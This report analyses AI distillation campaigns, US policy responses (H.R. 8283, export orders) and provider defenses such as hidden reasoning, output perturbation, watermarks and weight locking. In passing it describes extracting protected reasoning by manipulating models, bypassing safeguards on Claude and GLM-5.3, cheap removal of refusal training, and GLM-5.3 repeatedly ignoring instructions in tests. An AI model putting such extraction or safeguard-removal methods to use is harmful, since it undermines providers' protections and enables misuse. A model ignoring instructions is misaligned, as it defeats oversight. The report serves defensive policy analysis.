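In a White House memorandum on April 23, 2026, science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in distillation campaigns (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*). He also wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*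 (2026).

In the memorandum, the government promises to share information with American companies, develop best practices and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this a meaningful first step but objects that the memorandum names no specific penalties. The memorandum also does not address the chips that Chinese laboratories need to use what they collect, including chips rented abroad. The November rule on foreign data centers has since addressed part of the rental problem. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

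The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a diplomatic cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Reuters reports that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The September advisory provided some of the information and advice the White House had promised. It recommends that companies detect suspicious use, alter the answers they give suspected distillers and share intelligence.

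Congress has been considering penalties since April 15, when Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. According to IAPS, the bill would have the Commerce Department assess annually for three years which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from closed American models or run networks of fraudulent accounts. A committee of several agencies would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology.

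The president could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The government would publish a list of the attackers. Supporters such as FDD Action (2026) say the bill closes a loophole in the chip controls. FDD Action's summary still assigns the assessment to the State Department, but the committee moved it to Commerce in April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031.

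Congress had apparently not passed H.R. 8283 by November 15, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged it to do so and called for adding the accused laboratories to the Entity List. A second, milder bill appeared in October. According to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation.

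### Why export rules may not cover a model's answers

Adding a laboratory to the Entity List might not stop it from distilling American models. The export rules restrict controlled items, such as chips, and CNAS explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't currently count cloud computing or API responses among them. An American company would need a license to ship a server to a listed laboratory, but might not need one to let the laboratory query a model on a server in the United States. The listing would still oblige American companies to screen their customers, and might damage the laboratory's reputation.

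The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, but according to the September advisory, the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The November rule doesn't prevent such distillation either, because it controls where chips go, and a distiller can use chips that never leave the United States.

CNAS proposes that Congress pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. Until then, it proposes that the president declare a national emergency and forbid Americans to provide AI services to named foreign companies. The government would begin with blocking sanctions on resellers and a ban on AI services to the Chinese laboratories. If the laboratories continued, it would impose blocking sanctions on them too.

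Blocking sanctions would hurt a laboratory much more than a listing would. For example, they would prevent Microsoft, Amazon and Google from paying Moonshot for the right to host Kimi K3. But a laboratory would keep the answers it had already stored, so sanctions could delay only the capabilities that depend on answers it had yet to collect.

### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, ten days after CNAS described this gap, the government issued an export-control order telling Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It had released them three days earlier.

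Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Siddiqui describes the problem as a way to get the models to search code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too, and called the order disproportionate, according to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order was meant to prevent use by foreign nationals in general. Officials may have had China in mind, but accounts that say Anthropic withdrew the models over concerns about China go beyond the stated reason, which was not distillation either.

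The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode suggests that the government can quickly restrict access to a closed model, even if the ordinary rules don't clearly cover a model's answers. But an order that also shuts out American customers does too much harm to keep in force against distillers.

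The shutdown also makes it harder to explain how Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5, as the agencies claim. Moonshot had released K3 by July 22, and Fable 5 was offline for 18 of the days between its own release and that date. Moonshot therefore had at most about 25 days to collect the data and train on it.

### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that the law mostly doesn't treat distillation as theft, although American officials often call it that. A distiller doesn't copy the teacher's code, and copyright doesn't protect text that a model writes without enough human authorship. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, but a model's ordinary answers go to anyone with an account. Breaking a provider's terms of service is usually a matter of contract law.

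Sokhansanj sees a better case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, a customer with valid access generally doesn't break that law by using that access for a forbidden purpose. But someone who returns under a false identity after Anthropic has cut them off may well break it. On this view, the offense is using the false account, and the training that follows may be legal.

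IAPS wants Congress to amend H.R. 8283 to treat the companies the bill identifies as having engaged in trade-secret theft. That would help the government use another sanctions law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. Sokhansanj warns that such a definition could spread into private lawsuits and give AI companies a new right to control what others do with their models' answers. Because nobody knows how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, Sokhansanj would have CAISI study that first and would concentrate on fraudulent access in the meantime.

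### Objections from China and from researchers

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common practice that American companies use too. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

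Some American companies also distill other developers' models. Lambert notes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk answered "Partly." xAI's conduct is the closer parallel to the distillation campaigns because OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to build competing models, whereas the Chinese companies had published the weights Nvidia used for others to use.

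The White House and Anthropic object to distillers who get access through fraud, not to distillation itself. The White House memorandum calls distillation a "vital part" of building open models when developers use it legitimately, and Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distill their own models. The Chinese ministry's defense of distillation in general doesn't address the accusation of fraud.

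Lambert accepts that American companies should stop the abuse of their APIs, but would call it abuse or jailbreaking, not a "distillation attack". Academic groups and small companies depend on distillation, as do Lambert's colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert expects that if lawmakers come to see distillation as a crime, they will write vague rules that make researchers and small developers afraid to use it. These groups could also lose nearly all Chinese open-weight models, which have no immediate American substitute, while Chinese companies would probably keep distilling anyway.

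H.R. 8283 addresses part of this concern. CNAS notes that the bill lists specific kinds of unauthorized access and applies only to entities with links to a country of concern, so it would not cover an American university. But these limits don't protect an American company that uses Moonshot's models if Moonshot is sanctioned. IAPS proposes going further by barring federal agencies from using models from companies like Moonshot, with an exemption for research and national security.

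*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that critics also say the bill relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time. They want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want it to require a public summary of the evidence against each company on the attackers list, so that the government can't rely only on what AI companies tell it. The errors in the September advisory are a good argument for that requirement.

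Lambert also relays an argument by the investor Kevin Xu that cutting Chinese laboratories off from American models could backfire. While the laboratories depend on those models, they may not learn the methods they would need to surpass them. Without access, they might have to develop those methods themselves. A crackdown could then delay Chinese laboratories in matching what American models can already do, but make it harder for American companies to keep their lead in the long run.

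## What model providers can do to make distillation harder

Companies that run closed models can make distillation harder without waiting for new laws. They can lower the compute multiplier $m$ in the delay formula by selling answers that are less useful for training a student model, or lengthen the wait for access $a$ by making answers harder to collect. Nearly all of these measures also have some downside for honest customers.

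### Why a useful answer is also good training data

When a customer asks Claude to repair a program, a working repair is both what the customer wants and what a student model should learn to imitate. In DistillGuard (March 2026), Jiang tested whether a provider can avoid this problem by changing its answers before customers see them. Jiang applied nine defenses to the 10,000 Qwen3-14B answers used in the baseline described earlier, then trained a fresh copy of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version.

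Three of the defenses used another model to reword the answers. Three more replaced some correct answers with plausible wrong ones. The rest cut answers off at a fixed length or removed everything but the final result. The table's last column shows how much each defense hurts honest customers, measured by the average drop in the teacher's own scores.

| Defense | Student on MATH-500 (%) | Student on HumanEval+, programming (%) | Student on MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | Loss in teacher's scores (%) |
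|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 0 |
| Light rewording | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0 |
| Medium rewording | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4 |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1 |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6 |
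| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4 |

Removing the step-by-step working was the only defense that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Training the student model on wrong answers made it slightly worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or programming. No defense lowered the programming score by more than 2.5 points. Jiang suggests that a student can learn from a program without an explanation because the program itself contains the solution.

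The drop to 31.4% doesn't show that the defense would stop a real distiller. The student had scored 68.4% before any training, so a distiller who checked the result would have kept the original model. The defense also cut the teacher's score on the same test from 78.4% to 12.6%. Removing the intermediate steps from a finished answer shouldn't make the answer wrong, so the procedure may have removed many final answers too, which could explain part of the student's decline.

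Jiang's explanation for the failures probably applies beyond this experiment. A student can learn about as much from a reworded answer if it is still correct and contains about the same information. A provider that wants to protect its answers must therefore make some of them wrong, leave information out, or use a defense that doesn't change the answers.

Withholding part of a model's output works best when that part is more useful for training a student model than it is to customers. Most customers never look at token probabilities, for example, and many providers have restricted access to them. Reasoning traces are a more important case, because a customer who wants a working program can often do without the thousands of tokens of trial and error that came before it.

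### Hiding or summarizing the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026). The commercial models in the Distillation Game (Allouah and colleagues, May 2026) also returned summaries. A small student model trained on those summaries scored 52% to 55% on school problems, compared with 57% when trained on an open-weight teacher's full traces and 3.4% when trained on final answers alone. The teachers differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but Allouah and colleagues warn against assuming that summaries remove the risk.

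Full traces seem to matter more for difficult work. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes an experiment in which a model of the GPT-6 Astra class did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full traces, then gave both some light reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports these scores on two hacking tests, with the largest allowance for reasoning, about 520,000 tokens:

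| Test and stage of training | Summaries (%) | Full traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after imitation | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after imitation | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces did better in every row. But with only about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. On both tests, reinforcement learning raised the student trained on summaries above the level that full traces had reached through imitation alone. A laboratory can therefore make up for some of the missing reasoning with reinforcement learning. It must run that training on its own chips, so hiding the reasoning moves some of the work onto hardware that chip controls can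 limit.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They object that most tests of defenses stop right after imitation, although a real distiller would keep training. In their experiments, data easily obtained from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI still found a gap after reinforcement learning, but it used light training and different tasks, so the results may not conflict.

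Distillers also try to get the hidden traces themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, starting in early July 2026, manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that attempted this, though not all succeeded. OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot.

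OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse such requests, and added filters that check both requests and answers. In its own tests, six attacking models that changed tactics as they went tried to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a distiller would need about 500 attempts for each trace instead of about two. But a distiller needs only one effective method, and one may work much better than the average.

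These protections affect honest customers. If a developer's software shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation, OpenAI's newer models discard the hidden reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes time, costs money and can make the answer worse. Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may have to pay for blocked requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). A company that sends a million requests a day could have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked.

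Some customers need to see a model's reasoning. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that a reasoning trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. Without it, someone who runs the agent may not notice until it has done damage. Hiding traces to make distillation harder therefore reduces a model's usefulness more for customers who have to supervise long, independent work than for those who only want a result.

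### Altering answers so that they teach less

A provider can also change how the model chooses its words. In antidistillation sampling (ADS), the model favors words that are likely to make a student worse, using a small stand-in model to estimate the harm. Allouah and colleagues developed a cheaper method called Product-of-Experts (PoE). If the teacher gives word $i$ a probability of $p_i$ and the small model gives it $s_i$, the provider chooses words with probabilities proportional to

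$$p_i^{1-\gamma}\, s_i^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher is 90% sure of one word and gives another 10%, while the small model gives each 50%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the first word's probability falls to about 68%. The answer then reveals less of what the teacher knows and the small model doesn't.

Both methods look strong if the student trains on every answer equally. But a distiller can give more weight to the answers that help its student most, and little to the damaged ones. Allouah and colleagues trained both kinds of student on GSM8K:

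| Defense | Teacher's score (%) | Student with equal weights (%) | Student that adapts (%) | Time to write an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82.1 | 34.3 | 51.5 | 2.9× |
| PoE | 81.6 | 39.3 | 49.5 | 1.6× |

ADS cut the student's score by only five points once the student adapted, down from an apparent 23. Honest customers also lost five points of accuracy and waited almost three times as long. PoE burdened customers less and left the reasoning easier to check, but it cut the adaptive student's score by only about seven points. The results on MATH follow the same pattern. These figures may overstate the protection, because the distiller in this experiment sent no additional requests.

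Libon and colleagues (June 2026) explain why a defense can't simply be called effective or broken. They describe a distiller partly by its query budget, the number of requests it can send, and its data budget, the number of different problems it has. Earlier tests usually made the two equal, so the distiller asked about each problem once. In practice, good problems are hard to find, but a distiller can easily ask about the same problem again.

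Libon and colleagues kept the data budget at 5,231 school problems and tested ADS at five strengths. Deleting repetitive passages from the answers, which takes no extra requests, restored much of the performance the student models had lost. When the query budget was twice the data budget, the student models recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings. A provider can't easily forbid repeated requests, because honest customers also ask again when they get a bad answer.

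An API's features also affect how hard distillation is. When Libon and colleagues could supply the first word of each answer, ADS had almost no effect at any of the five strengths if the query budget was large enough. Some companies still allow this, but Anthropic stopped allowing it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

A defense that lowers a student's score can also make the teacher's output much less useful to customers, which the score doesn't measure. Ma and colleagues' defense, which rewrites reasoning traces, cut the student's score on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose slightly. Allouah and colleagues found in the published data that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two. The defense had mostly deleted the reasoning, so customers would also learn little from the traces.

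### Marking outputs

A watermark doesn't make answers teach less, but it can help a provider prove later that someone trained on them. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favors one half. Ordinary text uses the favored half about 50% of the time. If a text of $n$ words contains $k$ from the favored half, its distance from chance is

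$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If 600 of 1,000 words come from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favors, $z = 6.3$, which is practically impossible by chance. A student trained on watermarked text may learn a weaker preference for the same words. If it used the favored half 51% of the time, the provider would need about 62,500 words to reach a $z$ of 5. The provider could easily generate that much text by running the student itself if the student's developer had published the weights.

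Jiang says watermarking doesn't harm quality but didn't test this. A distiller might weaken the mark by rewording the answers or mixing them with other text. If the distiller used the teacher only to grade its student's attempts, there would be almost no text to mark. The provider can also test a student only after someone has trained it. A watermark could support sanctions or discourage a company that fears them, but by itself it adds no delay.

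### Limiting volume and verifying customers

Usage limits on individual accounts do little to stop a distiller who has many accounts. At the average rate per account in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, a laboratory would need about 1,200 accounts to collect as many examples as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. One reseller ran far more accounts than that. A limit low enough to prevent collection on this scale would also block a busy programmer.

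Providers look for and close groups of accounts that act together. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). Javaheri and colleagues think defenses that analyze many requests together could work better than those that change single answers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. As an illustration, a laboratory that used to collect the data it needed in a week would now take between ten weeks and almost two years to collect the same amount. The reported reduction doesn't account for distillation that Anthropic fails to detect.

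A 99% cut to MiniMax's estimated share of the February campaigns would still leave 1.2 to 3.1 billion tokens, which may be enough for some purposes. That is not far below what DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1, and a narrow skill may need only a few thousand good examples. Limits on volume are therefore better at preventing the copying of broad ability than of a single dangerous skill.

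Verifying customers makes it harder for distillers to replace accounts that a provider has closed. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which distillers had exploited most. Since November 20, OpenAI has required companies to pass a review before they resell direct access to its models. Companies that build a model into their own app don't need the review. Honest students, researchers and small companies may have to wait longer for access or may fail the checks.

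Resellers can still recruit people who pass a provider's checks, and IAPS notes that resellers earn more as they sell more. IAPS therefore considers company defenses necessary but insufficient without legal penalties.

### How many months each measure adds

A provider can also reserve its strongest model for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Nobody outside that group can start distilling the model until the hold ends. The hold delays the capability by its full length only if the distiller is otherwise ready to start. With a tenfold compute gap, $g = 3$ and $m = 3$, a laboratory needs about 10 months even without a hold. If training takes three of those months, a hold of up to about six and a half months adds no delay. For a narrow skill with $m = 10$, the laboratory has enough compute from the start, so a two-month hold adds two months. The hold also keeps the model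 from every honest customer outside the group, including many defenders.

When a provider weakens its outputs, the added delay depends on how far the multiplier falls. The earlier formula for the months that distillation saves gives the result, with the ratio of the old multiplier to the new one in place of $m$:

| Change in the multiplier | $g = 3$ | $g = 10$ | $g = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
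| From 6 to 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| From 3 to 1 (no benefit left) | 9 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Nobody has measured how much any defense lowers $m$ for a frontier model. A fall from 3 to 2 seems a reasonable guess for hidden reasoning, since a student can still learn a good deal from summaries and recover more through reinforcement learning. That would add one to three months to the delay. The altered answers tested so far would probably add a few weeks at most against a student that adapts.

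Volume limits and customer checks lengthen $a$ instead. They might add several months if a lab needs tens of billions of tokens, but only days or weeks if it needs a few thousand examples and can buy them from a reseller. In the only reported real case, better safeguards may have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5 by a month or two at most.

### When another teacher is available

These estimates assume that the distiller can't switch to another teacher, but many Chinese developers switched to Gemini. Interconnects notes that many different APIs can do much of the work distillers want, although one is usually best.

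Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview shows the limits of one provider acting alone. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced the model, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which Z.ai allegedly distilled. GPT-5.5 scored 16.5 points lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so Anthropic's decision mainly kept that extra capability from being distilled. By late August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had closed most of that gap. Either Z.ai had found a better model to distill by then, or most of the improvement beyond GPT-5.5 came from its own reinforcement learning.

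Smaller providers and cloud companies may be the easiest to exploit, because they often lack the expertise to defend themselves. IAPS proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop minimum standards for all of them. Common standards would add more delay than further improvements at the best-defended company, because a distiller will choose the weakest provider with a good enough model.

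No API standard can protect an ability that an open-weight model already has. A distiller can run that model on its own chips, where no provider can ban it and only its compute limits how much it uses the model. Open-weight models match closed frontier models at hacking after about four to seven months, so API defenses protect a new hacking skill for about that long.

Better defenses against distillation could preserve the delay from chip controls for longer if they also slowed the companies that publish weights. If those companies depend on distillation as much as the American agencies believe, the defenses would lengthen the release lag, which would delay even the small group that never distills. If they depend on it less, as Lambert thinks, the lag would hardly change.

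## Delaying, limiting or altering weight releases

Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the delay by publishing weights later, withholding them, or making the model less dangerous before release. How much any one developer can lengthen it depends mostly on what the others publish.

### Why the earliest release sets the delay

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Raschka compared it two days later with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, where the best closed model scored 368:

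| Model | Weights published | Score | First closed model with that score | Days behind on December 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4 | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1 | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Because K3.1 Pro was already available, Ergo didn't shorten the delay on general ability, and Amazon wouldn't have lengthened it by keeping Ergo's weights private. Ergo could still be the first open-weight model with some particular skill, since the index averages several tests.

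If Moonshot had withheld K3.1 Pro instead, an ability that appears at a score of 323 would have become downloadable 27 days later, with Ergo. An ability that appears only at 337 would still not be downloadable, because no other open-weight model scores that high.

More generally, suppose one developer could publish a matching model $L_1$ months after the closed one, and the next developer could do so after $L_2$ months. If the first developer waits an extra $H$ months, it adds

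$$\min(H,\; L_2 - L_1)$$

months to the delay. If three laboratories could publish after four, four and a half and seven months, and only the quickest waits an extra three months, the delay grows by two weeks. If the two quickest both wait three months, it grows by three months.

One developer withholding its weights therefore matters when its model is well ahead of other open-weight models in the relevant ability. It can also matter when other developers would have built on those weights, as Cursor did with Moonshot's, because it delays their models too.

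### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so limiting Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 could slow open-weight developers only by keeping them from distilling the model. The limit mainly gave the selected organizations earlier access to the new hacking ability, 63 days before other customers got Claude Fable 5 and 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

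Fasano and colleagues describe this period as a head start for defenders and think it is now over. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the test results behind that view. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

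Some restrictions have remained in place after the head start ended. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organizations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Those models still outperform any that can be downloaded. Anthropic's Mythos 5 solved 247 ExploitGym tasks in six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

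### Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a release.

During the hold, selected security companies tested the model in controlled settings, and only vetted partners could use its most sensitive features. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws. According to the ChinaTechNews news item *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company also screened risky requests, monitored what the model did and trained it to refuse malicious tasks.

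Downloaded weights include the refusal training but not the screening and monitoring, which run on a provider's servers. Someone with a private copy can remove the refusal training for about $1,200, according to Vonk.

Tests after the release suggest that the safeguards were weak to begin with. Anthropic's researchers got around them with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In separate tests, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne.

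Z.ai also changed its license. It had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, which sets almost no conditions. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the GLM-5.3 license requires a security review only from organizations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to sell access to the model. This requirement covers large cloud companies but not someone who downloads the model for an attack.

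The hold added at most 14 days to the delay, and perhaps much less. Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap between launching Kimi K3 in July and publishing its weights, apparently without citing safety, so Z.ai might have waited a week or more anyway. DeepLearning.AI reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, apparently while still holding back the large one. If the smaller model shares much of the hacking ability, the hold delayed access to that ability even less.

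Z.ai could have lengthened the delay much more, because GLM-5.3 was well ahead of other open-weight models at building attacks. Kimi K3, the strongest of them in the British and American institutes' tests, did not build a complete attack in any of 41 tasks. The next major Chinese release, K3.1 Pro, came 68 days after GLM-5.3's weights. If K3.1 Pro is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have added up to 68 more days without its competitors' cooperation, and if it isn't, Z.ai could have added more.

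### Removing hacking material from the training data

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained.

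Moonshot published the two models' weights about 100 days apart. The removal canceled about a sixth of the growth in hacking ability between them, or roughly two and a half weeks of progress if that growth was steady. It might be closer to four weeks, because the last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain.

The modest effect isn't surprising, because an attacker needs to understand how programs work and where they fail, and a model can learn most of that from ordinary programming. Moonshot sells its model to programmers, so it could hardly remove programming from the training data. Removal might work better for biological weapons, where more of the danger may lie in specific facts that most customers never need.

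A skilled laboratory could presumably also restore what Moonshot removed, using further training like Z.ai's. A small group without the practice environments and expertise is less likely to manage this, but it may find 81% good enough or use GLM-5.3 instead.

Honest users also lose some ability, because a company checking its own software for flaws needs many of the same skills as an attacker.

### Weights that are hard to retrain

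Another approach is to publish weights that people can run but can't easily train further. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, DLR-Lock, in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. It uses the fact that training a model takes more memory than running it. A computer that is only running a model can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. During training, the computer has to keep these outputs, or recalculate them, to work out how to change each weight.

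Language models contain large blocks of weights called MLPs, usually one in each layer. DLR-Lock replaces every MLP with a long chain of thin layers that gives nearly the same output and has about as many weights in total. Each thin layer turns a list of $d$ numbers, $h_i$, into the next list:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha_i\, U_i\, \sigma\big(V_i\, \text{norm}(h_i)\big)$$

$V_i$ compresses the list to only $r$ numbers, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function, and $U_i$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers. The factor $\alpha_i$ sets how much the layer changes the list, and "norm" rescales it. A thin layer has about $2dr$ weights, so an MLP with $P$ weights becomes a chain of about

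$$L = \frac{P}{2dr}$$

layers, where $L$ is the length of the chain, not the release lag. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B has 28 MLPs of about 9.4 million weights each, and $d = 1{,}024$. With $r = 32$, each MLP becomes about 144 thin layers, for a total of around 4,000. Running the model takes about as many operations as before, but training it means keeping or recalculating $d$ numbers per token for every thin layer.

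To lock a model, its developer first trains each chain to imitate the MLP it replaces. Small errors add up across the model, so the developer then uses distillation in its original form, training all the chains together to match the original model's output probabilities.

Sakamoto and colleagues tested the lock by training the locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on the same text. The unlocked model needed 4.8 times fewer tokens to reach the best result the locked one achieved. The locked model also took eight operations per weight and token instead of six, because it had to recalculate intermediate results. Together, these make training at least

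$$4.8 \times \frac{8}{6} = 6.4$$

times as expensive. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best result. In chip time the difference was 109-fold, but Sakamoto and colleagues say this overstates the cost to an attacker with better-optimized software.

A 6.4-fold increase wouldn't stop many attackers. Adapting GLM-5.2 with ten million tokens would cost less than $3,200, up from the earlier estimate of less than $500, and removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost about $7,700 instead of $1,200. The lock would be a bigger obstacle to extensive training like Z.ai's. If that training used a tenth of the compute of GLM-5's pre-training, the lock would raise its cost from about $1.4 million to about $9 million. These figures assume that the lock works as well on a model with over a thousand times as many weights, which the experiments on small models can't establish.

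A laboratory that can afford such training could also undo the lock by turning each chain back into an ordinary MLP. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that undoing the lock would cost about as much as applying it. The conversion works best with text similar to the model's original training data, which usually only the developer has. But if anyone does this once and publishes the unlocked weights, everyone else can download them, so the earliest release determines the delay here too.

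The lock also has disadvantages for honest users. Qwen3-0.6B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Models locked by their own developers may lose less. With the strongest lock, the larger Qwen3-8B took 22% longer than without it to process a long document, and more than twice as long to process the same amount of text in short pieces. A hospital that wants to train the model on its own records would face the same added difficulty as an attacker.

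The lock doesn't restrict people who use the model as released. GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox without further training, so a locked version would have been just as dangerous in that experiment. The lock also doesn't prevent distillation, because training a student model requires only the locked model's outputs.

### Publishing no weights at all

In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg. Alibaba says the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. If it does, anyone who wants a private copy of a model that capable has to wait until another developer publishes one.

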